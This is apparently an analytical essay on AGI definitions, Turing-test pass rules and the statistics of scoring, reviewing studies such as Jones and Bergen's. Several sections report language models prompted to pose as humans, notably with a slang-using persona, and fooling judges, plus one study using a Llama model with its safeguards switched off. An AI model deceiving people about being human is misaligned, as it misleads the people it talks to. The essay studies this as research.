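These figures don't make Barnett's test the easiest of the group, because its difficulty comes from the people in it. A machine that fools half of a panel of strangers in five minutes might fool almost none of a panel of experts in two hours. If each of Barnett's judges identified the machine 90 per cent of the time, the machine would pass only about 3 per cent of tests with three judges, and about 0.2 per cent with ten. His pass rule is lenient enough that the result depends heavily on finding the right people.

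### What repeated attempts do

All these percentages are for one attempt. As with the parity question, a machine with a 10 per cent chance of passing each session has a 27 per cent chance of at least one pass in three sessions and a 65 per cent chance in ten.

Three sessions is a realistic number for the bet, two early ones and the final one in 2029. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session but must find the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, can also call for one, but needn't hold more than two early sessions if they become a burden.

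Barnett's 2022 question, like Anthony's, requires only one pass and sets no limit on attempts. It resolves on the date somebody first publishes a credible document showing that a machine passed a suitable test. Different groups could enter different machines, so a pass that seems to show one system's ability might be the luckiest of many attempts by several systems.

In the parity exam, the machine at the 16th percentile has a one-in-five chance of passing a single sitting, so it would have about an 89 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

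These calculations treat the sessions as independent, which exaggerates the effect. A machine that can't follow a change of subject will probably fail for that reason each time, and judges who have read the earlier transcripts will know to test for it. In the extreme case, "10 per cent" means a one in ten chance that the machine has no detectable flaw and will always pass, and a nine in ten chance that it has one and will always fail. Its chance of passing all ten sessions would then be 10 per cent, the same as for one session. Real tests probably fall between independence and this extreme, and developers can also repair a flaw between sessions.

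One remedy is to require more than one pass. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argued that there is no single Turing test, only various tests that resemble it. He thought it better to ask whether a system had consistently passed many of them before many judges. The weakly general AI question seems to express the same idea by requiring a system to pass "reliably", but it doesn't define that with a number.

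The threshold for "reliably" would matter a great deal. A machine indistinguishable from a person would have a 69 per cent chance of fooling at least half of a four-judge Loebner panel in any one contest. If "reliably" meant doing so in at least nine contests out of ten, the machine would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. Adding the word to make the test more careful would then make it very hard to pass, for people as well as machines.

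### Which features make a test hard?

A machine that is indistinguishable from the human foils would do equally well with AI researchers and passers-by, and in two hours or five minutes. A flawed machine would do worse with researchers who know where to look for flaws and have time to look. A test therefore gets harder only for flawed machines when judges are experts, have more time, can ask anything and really want to expose the machine, and when the foils try to show that they are human. Including images and audio also helps, since it gives judges more places to find a flaw.

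However, the judges' expertise and hostility matter most when a machine is good enough to fool ordinary people. The chatbots of 2011 were so weak that four schoolboys exposed every finalist in ten-minute rounds, so professors with more time could hardly have done better.

Some other features make a test harder without making it a better measure of intelligence. A judge who knows the foils personally can defeat any machine. A judge who looks for typing errors will defeat a machine that types perfectly, until its developers make it produce errors. In Anthony's exam, a question that requires hands would have the same effect.

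Using few judges, foils and sessions mostly adds noise. An equal machine can fail and a worse one can pass, and adding or removing one person can change the odds considerably. Turing seems to have understood this. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) stresses that his test was statistical and that he imagined juries that would each "judge quite a number of times", sometimes with a real person.

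Adding more judges is not enough if the threshold is exact equality. An indistinguishable machine that must fool at least half of a hundred Loebner judges will pass only about 54 per cent of the time. The threshold also needs a margin for bad luck. Mitropolsky and colleagues include one in their definition of an indistinguishable machine, which requires that the judge be right no more than half the time plus a stated margin.

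Suppose the allowance is ten percentage points, so a machine passes if it fools at least 40 of the hundred judges. The indistinguishable machine then passes about 98 per cent of the time, and a machine that fools each judge 30 per cent of the time passes about 2 per cent of the time. With four judges and a threshold of half, those two machines pass 69 and 35 per cent of the time.

A test could also limit how far above 50 per cent a machine may score. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the logic of Turing's test, 50 per cent is the best possible result for a machine. Judges who pick GPT-4.5 as the human over real people 73 per cent of the time are still telling the two apart, even though they mislabel them. None of the imitation tests in the table penalises a machine for being judged human more often than real people are.

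Even a large test can mislead if the judges aren't really trying. Jones and Bergen's earlier paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), checked for this by including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. If judges had failed to expose ELIZA, they might have been guessing, and failing to expose GPT-4 would have been poor evidence that it seemed human. None of the rules in the table requires a control like this, though adding one would take very little effort.

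The parity exam could become much less noisy without becoming easier. Organisers could announce ten sittings in advance, each with new students, and require the machine to pass at least four. A machine equal to the students would succeed about 83 per cent of the time, and one at the 16th percentile about 12 per cent. This would require thirty students instead of three.

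## How do general-capability definitions differ from a single test?

A general-capability definition compares machines with people across a whole list of mental abilities or jobs, while the result of the parity exam depends on what the interviewers happen to ask. Holding the exam ten times would make its result steadier, but the result would still depend on their questions. Researchers have proposed dozens of general-capability definitions. The four below use a set of psychological tests with a total score, a profile with no total score, a scale of levels, and a comparison with paid workers.

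### Testing abilities one at a time

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its measure of AGI is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the psychometric theory on which most modern IQ tests draw. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and divides those into dozens of narrow ones. The paper adapts it into ten domains worth 10 per cent each. A system that masters all ten scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI.

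Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the system must say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. In another, it must say whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside have gone mouldy. To test long-term memory storage, someone might ask the system to repeat an address they mentioned earlier that day.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
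|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published newer ones. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still relied on their table. Models have since improved a good deal. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

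A current model would probably score above 57 per cent, but it's hard to guess by how much. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that proves new theorems would get no extra credit for them. A model that could reliably remember last week's conversations might gain several points, even if it was no better at anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without fixing a set of questions. Anyone can therefore test a system using the best material available, and developers can't raise the score just by training on published questions. However, two careful graders may give the same system different scores.

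*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties without combining them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Under the paper's protocol, people and machines do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tasks stay private, and an outside party audits the tasks and the results.

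A system's score in each faculty is then the percentage of people it outperforms, out of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This percentile can be low even when the system gets most answers right. If almost everybody gets at least 96 per cent of some simple memory tasks right, a machine that gets 95 per cent right outperforms almost nobody.

The protocol is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrated it with three imaginary systems and reported large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

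### Levels and jobs

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and the chess computer Deep Blue is an example of a narrow Exceptional system.

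These percentiles are demanding because they include only adults who are skilled at the task, so the comparison group changes from task to task. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults.

A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues didn't specify what share counts as most, but they expected it to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. They wanted a benchmark that testers could keep adding tasks to. They would deny a system a level if testers found things that people can typically do but the system can't.

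In 2023 Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, still placed the models of 2026 below Competent. But the consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, says that "competent AGI" is here, meaning a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would call such a system narrow. Todd and Forrester can both be right about the models, because they disagree mainly about what "competent AGI" means.

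A weakness of the scheme is that it has only two grades of generality. At the Competent level, a program that detects abusive comments and a language model that has mastered 40 per cent of office tasks would both be narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality in steps, one of which is success across most human cognitive domains.

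The definition in OpenAI's charter is based on outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", so its tasks come from the economy. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what a system can do, but point out that emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear price. They add that the law or public opinion might prevent a system from doing a job it can do, so a definition that requires actual replacement of workers as evidence could miss that ability.

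Hendrycks and colleagues keep the economic idea separate and call it "Replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also object to using profit as the measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but a product can make billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has.

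Researchers can test AI systems on samples of professional work without waiting to see whether companies replace their staff. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored roughly 55 to 85 per cent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50 to 55 per cent in business and law, and less than 25 per cent in education. These scores don't measure the percentage of workers replaced. A system that completes half the tasks in a law office probably replaces fewer than half the lawyers, because someone has to check which tasks it did correctly.

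### One exam or many measurements

| Approach | Who chooses the tasks | How results combine | Outcome | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Researchers, from a theory of human intelligence | Average of ten domains | A percentage, with AGI at 100 | Anyone's tests of the listed abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Researchers, in private | They don't | Ten percentiles | Audited tests and a human sample |
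| Morris and colleagues | Testers, who keep adding more | Percentile reached on "most" tasks | One of several levels | A benchmark that they left others to build |
| OpenAI's charter | Nobody in particular, since the list is the economy | "Most" work, by value | Yes or no | Evidence about jobs, or a panel's verdict |
| Parity exam | Three interviewers who want the students to win | Total marks, set against each student's | Yes or no | One successful sitting |

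The biggest difference is who chooses the tasks and when. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their ten domains without targeting one machine's weaknesses, while Anthony's interviewers may choose questions because they expect the machine to get them wrong.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores a definition lower on generality if someone can select or adjust the tasks when making a claim. The concern is that a developer could pick flattering tasks and then announce AGI. Hostile interviewers have the opposite motive but much the same freedom, so their exam would also score poorly on generality.

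Definitions that measure capability by degree are better for tracking progress, and they suit people who doubt that AGI will arrive on a particular day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. But a contract or a forecasting question needs a yes or a no, and OpenAI's own contract with Microsoft depends on one. Choosing a threshold easily turns a degree into a verdict, but a degree can be recovered from a test's verdict only if the organisers publish the scores.

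People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about AGI because they define it differently. Aguilera Briones considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim. Morris and colleagues' levels and Hendrycks and colleagues' scores did not support it, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. One person did all the scoring, and the sources were published in 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for today's models. Better models will remove the disagreement only if they satisfy all the definitions.

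### Turning ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues' total is an ordinary average, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this property compensability and thinks it makes lopsided systems look too good. His alternative uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

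M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of 1/s over all scores s. As p tends to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

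Suppose system A scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its average is 91. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 100⁹ × 10, about 79. Its harmonic mean is 10 / (9/100 + 1/10), about 53, and its minimum is 10. System B scores 60 in every domain, and system C matches A except that it scores 0 in the tenth domain.

| Rule | p | A: nine at 100, one at 10 | B: all ten at 60 | C: nine at 100, one at 0 |
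|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 91 | 60 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 60 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 53 | 60 | 0 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10 | 60 | 0 |

A's average score is 31 points higher than B's, but its lowest score is 50 points lower. A and C differ by ten points in one domain, which changes the average by one point and the geometric mean by 79.

Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5, using an earlier version of its scores that averaged 58 per cent. The result was 50 per cent with p at 0.5, 16 per cent with p at 0, and 0 with p at −0.5 or −1. He then averaged the results over every value of p from −1 to 1 to get a single figure of 24 per cent. GPT-4's score fell from 27 per cent to 7 per cent by the same method.

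The overall figure of 24 depends heavily on how zeros are treated. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a millionth of full marks, and got 16. If he had used one per cent of full marks instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39 and the overall figure about 36. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, so their scores can't show which replacement is more accurate.

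Fourati supported his figure by noting that it was close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the Pro version scored 18 per cent and another version 10 per cent. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85 per cent on those puzzles, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A model can improve that much on puzzles without improving its memory or hearing, so the earlier match was probably a coincidence.

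### Average or weakest score?

An average score can hide gaps in a system's abilities and differences between systems. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total score "could be misleading", because a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each draw on several mental abilities, models with similar overall scores had visibly different strengths across seven categories. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively, because its users can't tell where the gaps are.

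A single gap can make a whole answer useless. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 87.2 per cent on 615 questions under standard scoring, but 47.6 per cent under a stricter "Complete Answer" rule. A drop of this size is roughly what we would expect if small errors were spread across many answers. For example, a model that gets each part of a question right 87 per cent of the time, independently, would get all of a five-part question right only about half the time. A client who needs the whole analysis to be correct would care much more about the lower score.

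The minimum has worse problems as a measure of progress. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 gained at least some ability to reason, see and hear, and scored zero in only one, but the minimum was still zero. Fourati therefore considers the minimum too sparse to be practical.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list of abilities, because a longer list can lower the minimum score. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Reasoning scores 70 per cent as a single ability, but counting adaptation separately adds another zero to the list.

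People would also do badly. A blind mathematician would score zero for visual processing, yet no one would say she lacks general intelligence. Even the weaker requirement of scoring above the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would exclude most people. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would.

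Strict rules don't always hide progress, however. On the business questions, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, scored 63.9 per cent under standard scoring and 13.2 per cent under the Complete Answer rule. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the standard score rose by about a third, while the Complete Answer score more than tripled. Scores under a strict rule rise slowly while a system is far from the standard and quickly once it gets close.

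The right way to combine scores depends on how abilities work together. If a system does many unrelated jobs, a missing ability affects only the jobs that need it, so something like an average is fair. If every job needs every ability, the weakest ability limits them all. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to lean towards this second view, since they compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, but their total works like an average. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how much each faculty matters for real tasks.

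For now, it makes sense to publish all the scores, as both groups recommend. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure and describe this unevenness for safety reasons too. If readers insist on a single number, a count of the domains in which a model earns at least half marks would mislead them less than either extreme. GPT-4 did so in two domains and GPT-5 in five, which shows both the progress made and the distance left.

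### What a hostile judge does to the score

An adversarial test has a combining rule too, although nobody writes it down. The judge sets it by deciding how many questions to ask about each topic.

If a share w of the questions comes from system A's weak domain, its expected score is 100 − 90w. In a fixed exam that covers the ten domains equally, w is 0.1 and the score is 91, the same as the average. A judge who takes half the questions from the weak domain lowers the score to 55, and one who asks only about that domain lowers it to 10, the minimum.

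Interviewers have to find the machine's weak domain before they can concentrate on it. Suppose they have 30 questions, as in the worked parity exam, and begin with one from each of the ten domains. The machine answers nine correctly and misses the tenth. They spend the remaining 20 questions on the domain it missed, and it gets two right, for a total of 11 out of 30, or 37 per cent. If they had been able to practise on the machine beforehand, they could have asked all 30 questions in that domain, and it would have got about three right. On a fixed, balanced exam it would have got about 27. Anthony never settled whether interviewers may practise, and the answer partly determines which kind of average his exam measures.

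In a parity exam, the interviewers should look for the domain with the largest gap between the students and the machine, which may not be the machine's worst domain. A domain where the machine scores 80 and the students 98 is far more useful than one where the machine scores lowest but the students do even worse. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, full marks in every domain stand for human proficiency, so a low mark always looks like a large gap.

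Real judges don't always push this hard, as the small talk in Jones and Bergen's games shows. A two-hour interview also can't test some abilities, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Ng's test, which involves several days of remote work, would expose such a gap quickly.

### Generality depends on the tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a general proof of the link between hostile judges and minimum scores. It measures a system's generality by its average score on tasks drawn from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each task. For a finite set of tasks, the lowest average that any distribution can produce equals the system's score on its worst task. This is because shifting probability from one task to a lower-scoring one always lowers the average, and this can continue until the worst task has all the probability.

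The same system can therefore satisfy a definition of AGI under one distribution and fail it under another. In the worked exam, for example, the machine passed two of the four versions and failed the other two without changing. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, their probabilities, the scoring, and the resources the system may use. He also rejects worst-case definitions, because adding one hostile task to the list can ruin any system's result.

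Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's claim to be AGI, but his proof supports this only for systems near the threshold. Suppose a definition lets a system fail 5 per cent of tasks. A system that currently fails none loses its status only if more than 5 per cent of the probability moves onto tasks it can't do. If it already fails 4.9 per cent, moving about 0.1 per cent is enough. The same is true of systems near the pass mark on any other test.

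If a machine does at least as well as people on every task in a set, it does at least as well under every distribution over those tasks. Human-level AI is therefore not a matter of taste, though people can still disagree about what the set leaves out. The choice of distribution matters so much at present because AI systems are jagged, meaning they do better than people on some tasks and worse on others.

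The 57 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 depends both on the model's abilities and on their decision to weight ten domains equally. GPT-5 would score 97 per cent on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone, and 63 per cent if only memory storage were left out. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains, the theory behind the ten domains can also be set out as 16 broad abilities, six of which, mostly physical or sensory, are not among the ten. If all 16 were weighted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the extra six, its total would drop to about 36 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and because they publish theirs, anyone can recalculate the score.

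Burnell and colleagues don't weight the faculties against each other, but they still have to choose tasks within each one, so a machine's percentile for reasoning will depend on which puzzles are used to test it. Morris and colleagues use the word "most", which requires a tester to decide what counts as one task. Counting letters, essays and reports as three tasks gives writing three times the weight it would have if they were counted as one.

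The economic definition has the advantage that wages and prices supply the weights, so researchers don't have to invent them. But the weights change over time. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the system that mastered it gets less credit. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing the list of roles at a date. Aguilera Briones describes one such threshold, the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025.

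In Anthony's exam, three interviewers choose the mix of questions during the afternoon and may never write it down. If the machine fails, the students did better on at least one mix, but a different mix might have reversed the result. If it passes, these interviewers didn't find such a mix in two hours. Passing would be impressive if they had spent weeks learning the machine's weaknesses, but much less so if they had first used it that morning.

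## Have machines passed when judges try to expose them?

Machines have passed when the judges were ordinary people and the conversation lasted five or fifteen minutes. No trial published in 2026 or earlier appears to meet the conditions of Barnett's stricter test, which requires two hours of conversation, expert judges and determined expert foils. Results from the shorter experiments seem to conflict, since judges in one preferred a machine to real people in almost three-quarters of its games, while a machine in another fooled its judge in one game out of 37.

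### Short conversations with ordinary judges

The best evidence that a machine has passed is Jones and Bergen's experiment with GPT-4.5. They released it in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published a longer version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026 (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four five-minute games as the judge and four as the human whom the judge compared with the machine, for a total of 1,023 games.

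The judge saw both conversations side by side and could send each participant one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge asked each participant about four questions before deciding which was the person.

Jones and Bergen used two prompts for the language models. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and they included recent news and some details the human players would know. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human, including games from a later experiment with a longer time limit.

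| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent. ELIZA, again the control, scored 23 per cent, so the judges were not just guessing.

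The evidence that Meta's LLaMA passed is weaker. The students chose it as the human in 49 of 108 games, and Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the result is not significantly below 50 per cent. But with so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent, and at 36 per cent people would usually be able to tell the machine from a person.

Jones and Bergen think it doesn't matter that GPT-4.5 needed a persona, since every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass. Some of the credit belongs to Jones and Bergen, though, because they picked the persona and the models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The 73 per cent comes from new games, so it isn't just the luckiest result of that study.

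The students were harder to fool than the online workers. They could check whether someone knew the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus, and they asked more logic and maths questions. But the students also did better with all but one of the questioning approaches that Jones and Bergen compared, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference.

Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to make the participant abandon its instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models are trained on a great deal of text about both. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether the unusual approaches themselves improved accuracy or whether more skilful judges happened to use them.

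### Three times as long

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with longer games because five minutes is not much time. This time, 205 online workers played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human over the real person in 89 of 150 games.

That is a lower rate than GPT-4.5 achieved with online workers in five minutes, but the models differ, so the difference may have nothing to do with time. LLaMA gives a better comparison because it was tested at both lengths with the same persona and participants from the same site. Its rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. Each drop could be chance, but together they are weak evidence that ten more minutes helped the judges a little, though not enough for them to pick out the person reliably.

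Comparisons within each experiment are no clearer. In the five-minute study, where judges could stop early, those who took longer did slightly better against LLaMA and slightly worse against ELIZA. In the fifteen-minute study, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

### A game without a clock

Temtsin and colleagues object to any time limit. They suspect that a deadline pushes judges towards simpler questions. A program could also use up the time by writing long replies, though a limit of 300 characters per message makes this harder. Turing mentioned five minutes in his prediction but set no limit when he described the game.

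The games took place in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In 37 games the judge questioned a computer and a person, and in another 37 the judge questioned a man and a woman, to provide Turing's pass mark. Nobody played twice, so the experiment took 185 people. After practising on a dummy chatbot, the judge sat alone with two laptops, one for each conversation. When ready to decide in the computer games, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other.

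The computer ran GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges identified it in 36 of the 37 games. They took about 14 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for the games between a man and a woman. Only four games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims that a machine had passed were premature and short time limits may explain the earlier successes.

### Why the two results conflict

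The choice of pass mark can't explain the conflict, because a machine that fools one judge in 37 fails by any sensible standard. It could decide closer cases, though. If a machine has to mislead judges as often as the men in New Zealand did, in 57 per cent of games, GPT-4.5 passes easily, GPT-5 just passes with 59 per cent, and LLaMA just fails with 56 per cent in the longer games. But the 57 per cent mark comes from only 37 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from 41 to 72 per cent.

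The length of the games probably explains little. Most of the judges in New Zealand exposed GPT-4-Turbo in less time than Jones and Bergen's judges had with GPT-5. Their accuracy had no significant relation to how long they played. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which judges had only seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. People could therefore expose models of that generation without unlimited time.

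The age of the model probably matters most. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are much newer. Temtsin and colleagues showed that one old model failed clearly. They suggest that their result may extend to other language models, but that is hard to accept after GPT-5's performance in games of similar length.

The prompt may have made matters worse. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences, make frequent grammatical mistakes, and ask few questions. A student who writes formally but badly is a less natural character than a shy teenager who uses slang. The prompt also said that the model was a Canterbury student but included no facts about life there, whereas Jones and Bergen gave theirs the current list of psychology courses. The New Zealand judges and foils came from the same university, and that kind of shared background seems to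 have helped the San Diego students.

Shared background isn't always enough for judges to identify the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, with participants recruited through Tampere University. Only 36 people completed the experiment, so it is much weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's, but it suggests that a newer model can handle a smaller language and culture.

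Repeating the New Zealand experiment with a current model and a better persona could settle the argument. If judges with unlimited time still picked out the machine in nearly every game, Temtsin and colleagues would be right about duration.

### When judges can only watch

In both experiments, the judges could ask whatever they liked. A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), mostly removed that freedom. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

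Three of the tasks involved language: captioning a picture, replying to a word with the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three involved vision: naming an image's main colour, listing three things in it, and moving one's gaze across it. In each test, a judge saw a finished answer or conversation and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

The study's manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), gives the results for each task. The average in the table is the mean of the human judges' two recognition rates. It would be 50 per cent if they were guessing and 100 per cent if they were always right. The last column gives the same average for simple AI judges, which are programs that learned from examples labelled "human" or "machine".

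| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average, human judges | Average, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Better than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Worse than people |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Gaze | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

Human judges did only slightly better than guessing on every task. The AI judges usually did much better, even though they judged conversations from single sentences while the human judges read the whole exchange. However, the AI judges had far more practice. When Zhang and colleagues limited them to as few examples as some human judges had received, people did better than the AI judges on captions and equally well on conversation.

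These are weak tests of whether a machine can withstand hostile questioning, because nobody questioned it. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a live version as a phone app. A judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for up to 20 exchanges, and then said which was which. The judges were right every time, even when the human foils tried to pass for machines.

GPT-3.5 had been one of the better imitators when judges only read its conversations. In the live version, it sometimes answered an awkward question by saying it was an AI program, and the length and timing of its replies could also give it away. The researchers then ran 188 games with 28 people, using a Llama model with its safeguards switched off. The judges now made mistakes, but fewer as the number of exchanges rose.

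The contrast supports Turing's choice of a live interrogation and gives reason to discount any claim of a pass based on finished answers.

### Can an AI judge catch what people miss?

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each pair had one conversation with a person and one with a machine, and the judge had to say which was which. The original human judges had got about 55 per cent of these pairs right. GPT-5.5 got about 76 per cent right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, about 89 per cent.

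The persona fooled most of these judges. When the machine had only the plain prompt, or was a program with no prompt, Claude was right 96 per cent of the time and people were right 69 per cent of the time. Against machines with a persona, Claude fell to 59 per cent and people fell to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

GPTZero did about equally well in both cases. It relies heavily on how predictable the wording would be to a language model, and model-written text can be as predictable in a shy teenager's slang as in an encyclopaedia entry. This method works less well on ELIZA, which doesn't write like a modern language model. GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 spotted it every time.

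Given these results, the 73 per cent shows only that those human judges couldn't distinguish GPT-4.5 from a person. Its messages differed from a person's in ways that software could detect, even in a five-minute chat, but the judges missed the difference or took it as evidence for the wrong answer. The best AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against current models.

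Hager and colleagues also found no simple relation between a conversation's length and the verdict's accuracy. But all these conversations were short, and the AI judges had to rely on questions somebody else had asked. They might do better if they could choose their own.

Other AI judges have done poorly. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The judges used by Hager and colleagues may have done better because they were told that exactly one conversation in each pair involved a machine. A judge without that information can call almost everyone human and miss nearly every machine. Several of the nine AI judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, showed this bias. The nine averaged 45 per cent accuracy and the best reached 63 per cent, compared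 with 73 per cent for people.

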